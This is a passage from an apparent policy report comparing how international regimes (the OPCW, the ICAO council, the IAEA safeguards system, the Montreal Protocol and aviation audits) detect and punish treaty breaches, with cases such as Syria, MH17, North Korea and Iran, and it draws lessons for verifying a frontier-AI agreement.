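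The suspension came four years after the Ltamenah attacks and had little effect on Syria's behaviour. The OPCW kept reporting that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was inaccurate and incomplete. Syria's behaviour changed only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports, four naming Syrian government forces and one naming the Islamic State group (OPCW, 2026).

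Still, the parties achieved more than the Security Council, where Russia's veto protected Syria. Majority voting let them create an investigation that the treaty's drafters had not planned and impose a penalty over Russia's objections. But the investigators did not have the right of entry that a challenge inspection would have given them. Syria refused to let them in, so they relied on witness interviews, samples, satellite images and other material. They could do this because chemical attacks leave victims and debris, and many witnesses had left government territory. A concealed weapons laboratory would have been much harder to investigate from outside.

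### Flight MH17 and the aviation council

The 1944 Chicago Convention governs international civil aviation. Article 84 allows either state in a disagreement about the convention to ask the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for a decision if negotiation fails. The council consists of government representatives, and a member may not vote on a dispute it is party to. Either side can appeal the decision to the International Court of Justice or a tribunal both sides agree on.

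States have brought roughly ten disputes to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Council, mostly over closed airspace. India filed the first in 1952, after Pakistan restricted flights near its border with Afghanistan, and the two governments negotiated a settlement. In 2017 Qatar complained about neighbours that had closed their airspace to its aircraft, and it dropped its cases after a political reconciliation in 2021. The council tended to encourage such settlements instead of ruling on disputes. It first decided a dispute on the merits in 2025, in the MH17 case, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case*.

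A Russian-made Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. A year later, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to create an international criminal tribunal. The Netherlands and Australia formally held Russia responsible in 2018 and began talks with it, but Russia withdrew from the talks in October 2020.

In March 2022 the two countries filed a case under Article 84. They relied on Article 3 bis of the convention, which requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". Russia argued that the council had no jurisdiction, and the council rejected that argument in March 2023. After further written submissions and hearings, Russia stopped taking part in June 2024, but the case continued.

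According to ICAO, its council voted on 12 May 2025 that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". The council gave its full reasons later. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) dates the finding to 30 June, which is probably when the council adopted the written decision. In the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025), Dutch foreign minister Caspar Veldkamp called the ruling an important step towards truth and accountability.

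Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. According to AP (2025), it contested the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction, the facts and the procedure. It also claimed that Ukraine had supplied fabricated evidence and that the Netherlands, as an interested party, should not have overseen the investigation (Meduza, *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing*, 2025).

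The ruling shows that a council of governments can decide a serious case against a powerful state. Russia had no veto and had lost its seat on the council in 2022. The council did not need inspectors because the Netherlands and its partners had spent years collecting wreckage, intercepted phone calls and witness statements. In November 2022 a Dutch court had used much of this evidence to convict three men in their absence.

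The Netherlands and Australia want Russia to accept responsibility and pay damages, according to AFP's *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025), but under Article 86 of the convention, an appeal suspends this kind of decision until the court has ruled. The convention also provides for suspending the voting rights of a state in default, but that penalty would have to wait too. The court took about one year to decide its first appeal from the ICAO council, in the 1970s, and two years to decide Qatar's cases. If the MH17 appeal took two years, the judgment would arrive in September 2027, more than 13 years after the crash and more than five after the complaint.

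### Complaints between states about human rights

Several UN human rights treaties allow one state to complain about another to a committee of independent experts. No state did so until 2018, according to *Inter-State Complaints in International Human Rights Law*, a report by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. That spring, the committee for the convention on racial discrimination received three complaints. Qatar filed two, against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the State of Palestine filed one against Israel.

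The convention's procedure had gone unused for over 50 years, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an Amicable Solution in the Universal Human Rights System*. The committee first decides whether it can hear the complaint. A conciliation commission then tries to arrange an "amicable solution" and reports its findings of fact and recommendations. The parties to the dispute may reject the recommendations.

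Qatar and its neighbours suspended their cases after they reconciled. Palestine filed its complaint against Israel on 23 April 2018. CERD's *Inter-State communication submitted by the State of Palestine against Israel* (2019) dealt with the preliminary question of whether the two had treaty relations, which Israel denied. According to the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq (2021), the committee accepted the complaint for conciliation in 2021, so the case took three years to reach the fact-finding stage.

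A procedure run by independent experts can clearly still be slow. States can also be reluctant to use it, probably because few governments are confident enough of their own human rights record to accuse others. States have brought many more complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding, so governments may also avoid the UN procedure because they have little to gain from it.

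### Why states hold back and complaints fail

Fear of retaliation helps to explain why governments don't file complaints, but how much it deters them depends on their relationship with the accused. The Netherlands and Australia filed the MH17 case a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when their relations with Russia were so bad that they had little left to lose. When Qatar complained about its neighbours, they had already closed their borders to it. States seem more willing to complain once the relationship has broken down, which is also when the accused is least likely to cooperate. The US and China have a lot of trade at stake, so either government might prefer to raise a suspicious AI incident privately.

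Powerful allies matter too, but their influence depends on the voting rule. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. Syria fits this pattern, but its patron, Russia, couldn't have vetoed an inspection there and failed to prevent the suspension. A major power with its own veto hardly needs a patron. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. No party took the case to the Security Council under Article VI, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action. The United States and China also have vetoes there, so a complaint procedure for frontier AI that ended at the Security Council would be nearly useless against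 the two states where it would matter most.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual patterns in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would make it politically easier to start a case. It would not help with a model that became dangerous without an unusual amount of computing, and the parties would still have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual.

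Secret evidence is another difficulty, because a government that is certain of a violation from intercepted messages or a source inside a laboratory may be unwilling to show its proof to dozens of other governments. If it shows nothing, its accusation looks much like a false one. An inspectorate with its own right of entry can help, because the accuser only has to reveal enough to justify a visit, and the inspectors can then gather evidence that everyone may see. The challenge inspection was designed for this, but the accuser still risks the inspectors finding nothing.

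Having political representatives decide disputes is a weakness even when they reach a sound result. Members of the Security Council and the ICAO council answer to their governments, which have alliances and trade interests to protect. Abstaining is often their safest choice, as it was for the ten members who abstained in November 2022. Judges or independent experts would be under less of this pressure, though a losing state can reject their findings too. Excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote, as the ICAO council and the OPCW's challenge procedure do, at least removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

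The lack of an agreed method for establishing facts did the most damage in the two BWC cases. Cuba and Russia each asked for an investigation, and the parties had to argue about its design as well as the accusation. Norway and the United Arab Emirates could then reject Russia's proposal on procedural grounds alone. An AI agreement could avoid this by settling beforehand who may examine a model, which tests they will run, and how the developer must preserve logs and weights once a complaint is filed. The preservation rule would be especially important because a company can delete or retrain a model much faster than a state can clear out a chemical plant.

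## How do nuclear and chemical safeguards detect and punish a breach?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants routinely, without waiting for an accusation. Governments have already agreed what they must declare, how often inspectors may come and what they may measure, so they don't have to design an investigation during a dispute, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had to. The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for routine inspections of industry. These are separate from its challenge inspections, which no party has requested.

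The nuclear system is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for these agreements and covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 sites, and the IAEA reached conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

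The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have much lighter duties. Each offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion about these states covered only material in the selected facilities, and that the governments had lawfully withdrawn some of that material. An AI agreement with a similar exemption for the leading states would leave out most frontier developers.

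### Declarations, accounts and seals

A state first reports its nuclear material and the design of every plant that will hold any. Under the original rule, it could submit the design as late as 180 days before a new plant received nuclear material, by which time the building might be nearly finished. A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires design information as soon as the government decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

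Inspectors then check the plant's records much as auditors check a company's stock. They divide a plant into areas and calculate for each one:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 900 kg and has 397 kg at the end. That leaves 3 kg unaccounted for. If the combined measurement error is about 1 kg, the operator needs to explain the gap, but if the error is 5 kg, the gap could easily be due to measurement error alone.

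Measurement error is a serious problem at the largest plants. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Accounting alone can't rule out theft or diversion there, so inspectors also use cameras, radiation monitors and frequent sampling.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. An inspector counts the fuel in a store, seals the door and leaves a camera running. If at the next visit the seal is intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, the earlier count is still valid. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". Once inspectors lose it, they have to find and measure the material again.

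Routine inspections have limits too. The model agreement gives inspectors access only to agreed points in a plant and caps their time there. The cap for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. The IAEA normally gives a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, but it may make some visits unannounced. Iran's agreement also bars the IAEA from passing what it learns to any other state, apart from specific information that its Board needs.

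### How much material, and how quickly?

How often inspectors visit depends largely on two numbers. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The "timeliness" goal is how soon inspectors should detect that such a quantity has gone missing. It is based on how long the state would need to turn the material into weapon components, from a few weeks for pure plutonium compounds to up to a year for low-enriched uranium.

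| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises the share.

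At a large power reactor such as Iran's at Bushehr, each bundle of used fuel weighs a little under half a tonne and contains about 4 kg of plutonium, so two missing bundles would amount to a significant quantity. Because the plutonium is still in highly radioactive fuel, the goal is to detect a loss within three months, and inspectors should visit four times a year. The IAEA describes its June 2026 visit to Bushehr as part of a regular quarterly check. If Iran separated the plutonium from those two bundles and stored it, the goal would fall to one month and the store would need about twelve checks a year.

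The IAEA can visit less often where it has good evidence that a state has no hidden nuclear programme. Critics have long argued that the amounts of diverted material its inspections aim to detect are set too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

A state's nuclear material accounts can balance while it runs a second programme elsewhere. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, addresses this. A state that accepts it must also report uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also swab surfaces for microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment years after the equipment has gone. According to the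 IAEA, more than two-thirds of the states with safeguards agreements have an Additional Protocol in force.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a state can meet its basic safeguards duties without applying it. The IAEA then can't assure other governments that the state has no undeclared nuclear material.

If the IAEA cannot do its job with a state's answers and routine visits alone, it can ask for a special inspection of other places. Under the model agreement, the state must consent to this access. But if the IAEA's Board decides that a step is "essential and urgent", it can require the state to take it without delay, even during a dispute. Special inspections are very rare. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to look into its predecessor's activities, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

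### The Board's finding

The IAEA's Board of Governors consists of 35 states and can find a breach by majority vote, with no vetoes. It can find that a state has violated its safeguards agreement, which the agency's glossary calls non-compliance, or that the agency "is not able to verify" that the state has kept its material in peaceful use. The second finding does not require proof that anyone built a weapon or even moved any uranium. A state's refusal to admit inspectors can be grounds for it, whereas silence under the Vienna Document led at most to another meeting.

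The IAEA's penalties are mild. It can withdraw technical help, ask for the return of equipment and suspend a state's membership rights. For anything stronger, its Board turns to the UN Security Council. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board has considerable discretion over what counts as reportable and how long it may wait. The Council needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions.

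The Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Three of these cases shaped most of the system's development.

### Iraq and North Korea

In the 1980s inspectors visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and the nuclear material they found matched Iraq's records. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at several secret sites. The inspectors had no practical way of finding this out, because they went only to the places Iraq had declared.

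International inspectors learned of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council made a ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting inspections almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying enrichment equipment, but the inspectors had already photographed them. Over the following years, inspectors mapped the programme and supervised its destruction.

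Routine detection failed completely, but enforcement then worked unusually well because Iraq had been defeated and was under a trade embargo. The inspectors' influence did not last. In March 2003 they reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded that month anyway.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Laboratory analysis of samples from its Yongbyon complex showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more. American satellite photographs also seemed to show two hidden waste stores that could reveal how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found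 it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred it to the Security Council.

Inspectors had detected a false declaration within a year, using gram-sized evidence. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining, but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States in October 1994 stopped plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. It held for eight years. After it collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed nuclear sanctions only after that test, more than thirteen years after the refusal. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

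According to the IAEA, experience in both countries showed that verification must also focus on undeclared material and activities. This led to the Additional Protocol, which closed much of the gap in detection but left the Security Council's role unchanged.

### Iran before the war

An Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA spent years working out what Iran had done. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain activities and adopted a series of sanctions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

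Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and much more inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The IAEA could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but it lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges.

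Inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and Iran could not credibly explain them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over this material constituted non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this stock, so they had good knowledge of Iran's declared material until the attacks, even though Iran had been obstructing other parts of their work for years.

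### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June because of the danger. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement, but it negotiated new inspection procedures with Iran, which the two sides signed in Cairo on 9 September. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the same day the agency's Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium.

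In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency saw from satellite images that there was regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to visit, and Iran refused. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. Inspectors returned in June, but only to Bushehr. They still don't know the exact location of Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, which they had been due to examine when the earlier attacks started.

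Iran argued in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". That argument is reasonable for the wrecked enrichment plants, where unexploded bombs or contamination could be dangerous. But the IAEA lists thirteen declared facilities that escaped the June 2025 strikes. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran occasionally let inspectors into some undamaged sites after those strikes. In the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report, however, it admitted them only to Bushehr. Damage can't explain the later refusals at undamaged sites, although fear of further attacks might.

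The Board waited fifteen months after its finding to report Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said the Board had postponed this mandatory step to give Iran more chances to cooperate (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

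On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a US draft resolution to extend the mandate of a UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, although it had 11 votes in favour (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). They could not stop the Security Council from discussing Iran on 27 October, because vetoes don't apply to votes on the agenda.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, no country could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a participant in the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could block only the continued relief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025, and by their reading the sanctions returned that September.

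The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia and China maintain that the three countries had no right to use snapback and that the sanctions remain terminated. The US ambassador told the General Assembly on 1 October that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. Snapback can formally restore an obligation, but governments still have to apply it at their own borders, and Russia and China, two of the most important, don't accept that the obligation exists.

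By November 2026 inspectors still had no access to Iran's enriched uranium. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" for their return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A week later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the only inspections in the last quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, so inspectors had missed about seventeen checks on it. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of it remains at one site but can't confirm this.

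Iran's position had hardened too. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so Iran now treats access as something to negotiate rather than a duty.

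### Routine inspection of the chemical industry

Nuclear material is scarce and has few civilian uses, but thousands of ordinary factories make or use dangerous chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. It also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of those plants could switch to making weapons.

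| Group | Example and ordinary use | States declare plants above | Plants open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin; almost none outside research | Special rules; one tonne in total per state | Declared production facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol; inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year for most chemicals | 10 tonnes a year for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene; plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
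| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year for most plants | 200 tonnes a year |

Governments collect figures on past and planned production from companies and send them to the OPCW. Plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. An inspector can then compare a plant's planned output with its reported output and with the equipment on site.

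For a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and may stay up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 plants and those making other organic chemicals, they give five days' notice and normally stay one day. The OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, and Diplomat Magazine reports that it has completed well over 3,000 since 1997. Around 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so the OPCW would inspect an average plant about once every twenty years, though it visits riskier plants more often.

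Chemical companies worried about losing trade secrets, and some helped design the protections. The state can classify what it hands over, and OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work. The two sides can agree beforehand which parts of a plant are relevant. Inspectors can analyse any samples they take on site, with instruments set to recognise only chemicals in the OPCW's database. They can then learn whether sarin or one of its ingredients is present, but not the recipe for a company's new pesticide.

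These inspections have mostly found incomplete records and late or mistaken declarations, not weapons. This may be because they deter companies from helping a weapons programme, or because governments intent on cheating use other sites. The best-known accusations, against Syria and Russia, concerned state programmes, which routine visits to declared factories were unlikely to expose.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

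The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of chemical weapons that governments admitted having. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors checked the weapons against the declarations, sealed the stores and stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were running, to follow each batch from store to furnace or reactor. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

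The United States and Russia, which held the two largest stockpiles of chemical weapons, were both very late in destroying them. The Chemical Weapons Convention originally required destruction by April 2007 and allowed an extension only to April 2012. When it became clear that both countries would miss the second deadline too, the other parties let them continue, with additional reports and visits. Missing it breached a precise rule, but the other parties did not penalize them. That seems sensible, since both governments were paying for the work and letting inspectors watch it.

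Inspectors can verify the destruction of only the chemical weapons a state has declared, and Syria's declaration was incomplete. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can measure declared material very accurately, but both need intelligence, defectors, victims or luck to find the rest.

### What the systems cost

The IAEA spends roughly €160 million to €170 million of its regular budget on safeguards each year, or a little over €100,000 for each of 1,400 sites. Voluntary contributions add to this, and the safeguards department employs about 900 people. The OPCW has a budget of around €80 million to €90 million and about 500 staff. Both budgets are small compared with the industries involved. Destroying chemical weapons was far more expensive, and the American programme alone cost around $40 billion.

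The plants and governments also bear costs, such as keeping records, preparing for visits and sometimes interrupting production. The IAEA has complained that its own funding has not kept pace with demand. More money would pay for more visits and better laboratories, but it would not have given inspectors access to the tunnels at Isfahan.

Both systems took many years to build. The IAEA began work in 1957, adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961 and had a model agreement for the NPT in 1972. It gained the Additional Protocol only in 1997, after Iraq had exposed gaps in the earlier system. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention through the 1980s and finished in 1992, and it entered into force in April 1997. Negotiators could take that long partly because the underlying technology was changing slowly and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb was not falling rapidly.

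### Does detection matter if the Security Council won't act?

Critics say that safeguards are good at producing evidence, but that the UN Security Council often can't act on it. After the September referral, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China would block any pressure at the Council (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). Recent cases support him. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran after 2006 because Russia and China went along with them, which the two countries no longer do.

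Defenders of safeguards reply that other governments can act on the evidence themselves. The exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group make IAEA safeguards a condition for selling nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons, so a state that shuts out inspectors can lose suppliers without a UN Security Council vote. Governments can also impose their own sanctions, which are easier to defend when an independent agency has found a breach. Detection can also make a deal possible. The United States knew in 1994 which North Korean reactor to freeze because inspectors had been there, and negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal knew how many centrifuges Iran had.

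The reply is persuasive about bargaining, which twice limited a programme for several years without a war. The claim that safeguards deter cheating is harder to test, because a government that considered a secret programme and dropped the idea would rarely say so. According to the IAEA's glossary, the risk of early detection is expected to have a significant deterrent effect, but nobody can really quantify that effect.

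Most inspections find nothing wrong, which gives neighbouring states a reason not to start their own weapons programmes out of suspicion. Safeguards could therefore be worth funding even if they never led to punishment.

Detection can also encourage responses that damage the safeguards system. Israel and the United States attacked plants that the IAEA had been inspecting, and within two weeks the agency went from having verified nearly all of Iran's most dangerous uranium to not knowing where it was. The IAEA insists that states must never attack nuclear facilities, but it cannot protect them. Another government deciding whether to declare a new enrichment plant may now worry that this would give its enemies a target, and the Additional Protocol contains nothing to address that worry.

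## How are ozone, aviation and financial rules enforced without a court?

A government that fails to meet the international rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, airline safety oversight or money laundering can lose funding, export customers, air routes or foreign investment. Unlike nuclear safeguards, these rules do not rely on the UN Security Council for serious penalties, and in practice they do not rely on courts either.

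### Counting ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. When they reach the stratosphere, sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* of 1987 added precise limits to the vague 1985 convention. It covers the chemicals in its annexes, "whether existing alone or in a mixture", so a company can't escape the limits by blending a CFC with another substance. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010.

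Each party reports its figures every year, using a simple definition:

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a country makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, imports 30 and exports 20, its consumption is 110 tonnes. This calculation doesn't require counting refrigerators. The protocol's secretariat can also compare one country's reported imports with the exports other countries report.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave governments a reason to join. Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with a country outside the protocol, unless that country shows that it complies with the limits. A country that stayed out would have lost most of its legal suppliers and customers. Developing countries that joined could also get money from the Multilateral Fund, which has spent several billion dollars converting their factories. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. The trade ban was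 probably not the only reason they joined, since chemical companies were already selling substitutes.

### When a party misses its target

*Annex II* (1998), the non-compliance procedure published by the UN Environment Programme, provides three ways to start a case. A party can submit a written concern about another party, with supporting information. The secretariat can question a party about a possible breach it notices in the figures. A party can also report itself, explaining why it can't comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". Governments have very rarely accused each other, so nearly all cases begin with the secretariat or the party itself.

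A party accused by another has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it. Within six months of receiving the complaint, the secretariat must send the file to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that normally meets twice a year. The committee looks for the causes of the problem and an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A party involved in a case may not help write the recommendations, even if it sits on the committee. At their annual meeting, all the parties then decide what to do.

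UNEP's 1991 draft *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* already contained the main options: help with data, technology and money, then cautions, and finally suspension of rights and privileges under the protocol. A suspended party can lose the right to trade with other parties.

Much of the committee's work is bookkeeping. In 2025, for example, Armenia asked to revise its consumption figures for 2020 to 2022. These figures set the baseline for its limits on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, so a higher baseline would let it use more. The committee decided that Armenia had not provided enough evidence for the change, according to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, which by then had more than 1,000 entries.

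The 1985 parent convention also has a dispute clause, which provides for negotiation and mediation, followed by arbitration or the International Court of Justice if both sides have accepted them. No government appears to have used the clause. A court would have trouble calculating how much harm one country's CFCs had done to another, and it could not pay the polluting country to close its factories.

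In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Its economy had shrunk badly since the Soviet collapse, and it had little money to convert its factories. The parties treated the statement as a report of Russia's own expected non-compliance. That December, over Russia's objections, they made its international funding depend on progress and better data, and allowed it to export the controlled chemicals only to certain other former Soviet republics.

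Russia counted as an industrialised country, so it did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund. Money came instead from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and from governments that paid through the World Bank to close the CFC plants. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late. The conditions worked largely because Russia wanted the money and had no strategic reason to keep making CFCs. A government hiding a valuable programme would have much less to gain from reporting itself.

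### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

Annual reports are of little use if a factory produces CFCs illegally and its government doesn't know or doesn't say. By 2010 the protocol had banned new production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, almost everywhere. But in May 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, while reported production was close to zero. Their measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

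That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to trace around half of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

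Measurements from outside China exposed a problem that the official figures had missed, without inspectors needing permission to enter. But scientists took more than five years to notice and announce the change. They have never fully explained the rest of the rise, partly because monitoring stations cover only some regions. The parties also never formally found China in non-compliance. The response still worked, probably because the illegal factories were also breaking Chinese law and the government lost little by closing them.

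### Aviation audits and the rating of Thailand

ICAO, the aviation organization whose council ruled on Flight MH17, has also run routine audits since 1999 of how well governments certify and inspect their own airlines. The auditors check whether a country has suitable aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way of making airlines fix problems. If they find a serious gap, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern" rather than grounding aircraft, and other governments decide how to respond.

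Under the Chicago Convention, a government has to accept another country's aircraft and crew certificates only if that country's standards are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. It can therefore restrict flights from a country with poor oversight without breaking the treaty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates countries for this purpose. Category 1 means that a country's oversight meets ICAO standards. A Category 2 rating stops a country's airlines from starting or expanding services to the United States, including by selling seats on a partner's flights (The Star, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, 2025).

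Thailand had held a Category 1 rating since 1997, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA* (2025). In early 2015, ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses there. The Nation's *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights* lists gaps in the law on the regulator's powers and too few qualified flight inspectors, especially for the aircraft types Thai airlines flew. ICAO published its safety concern in June, and the FAA lowered Thailand to Category 2 in December.

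Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, CAAT, rewrote its rules and recertified its airlines. It resolved the ICAO concern in 2017 and hoped to regain the US rating in 2018, but the FAA didn't begin its reassessment until November 2024. CAAT (2025) reports that the final assessment took place from 10 to 12 March 2025 and that Thailand had resolved all the findings. The FAA restored Category 1 in April, more than nine years after the downgrade.

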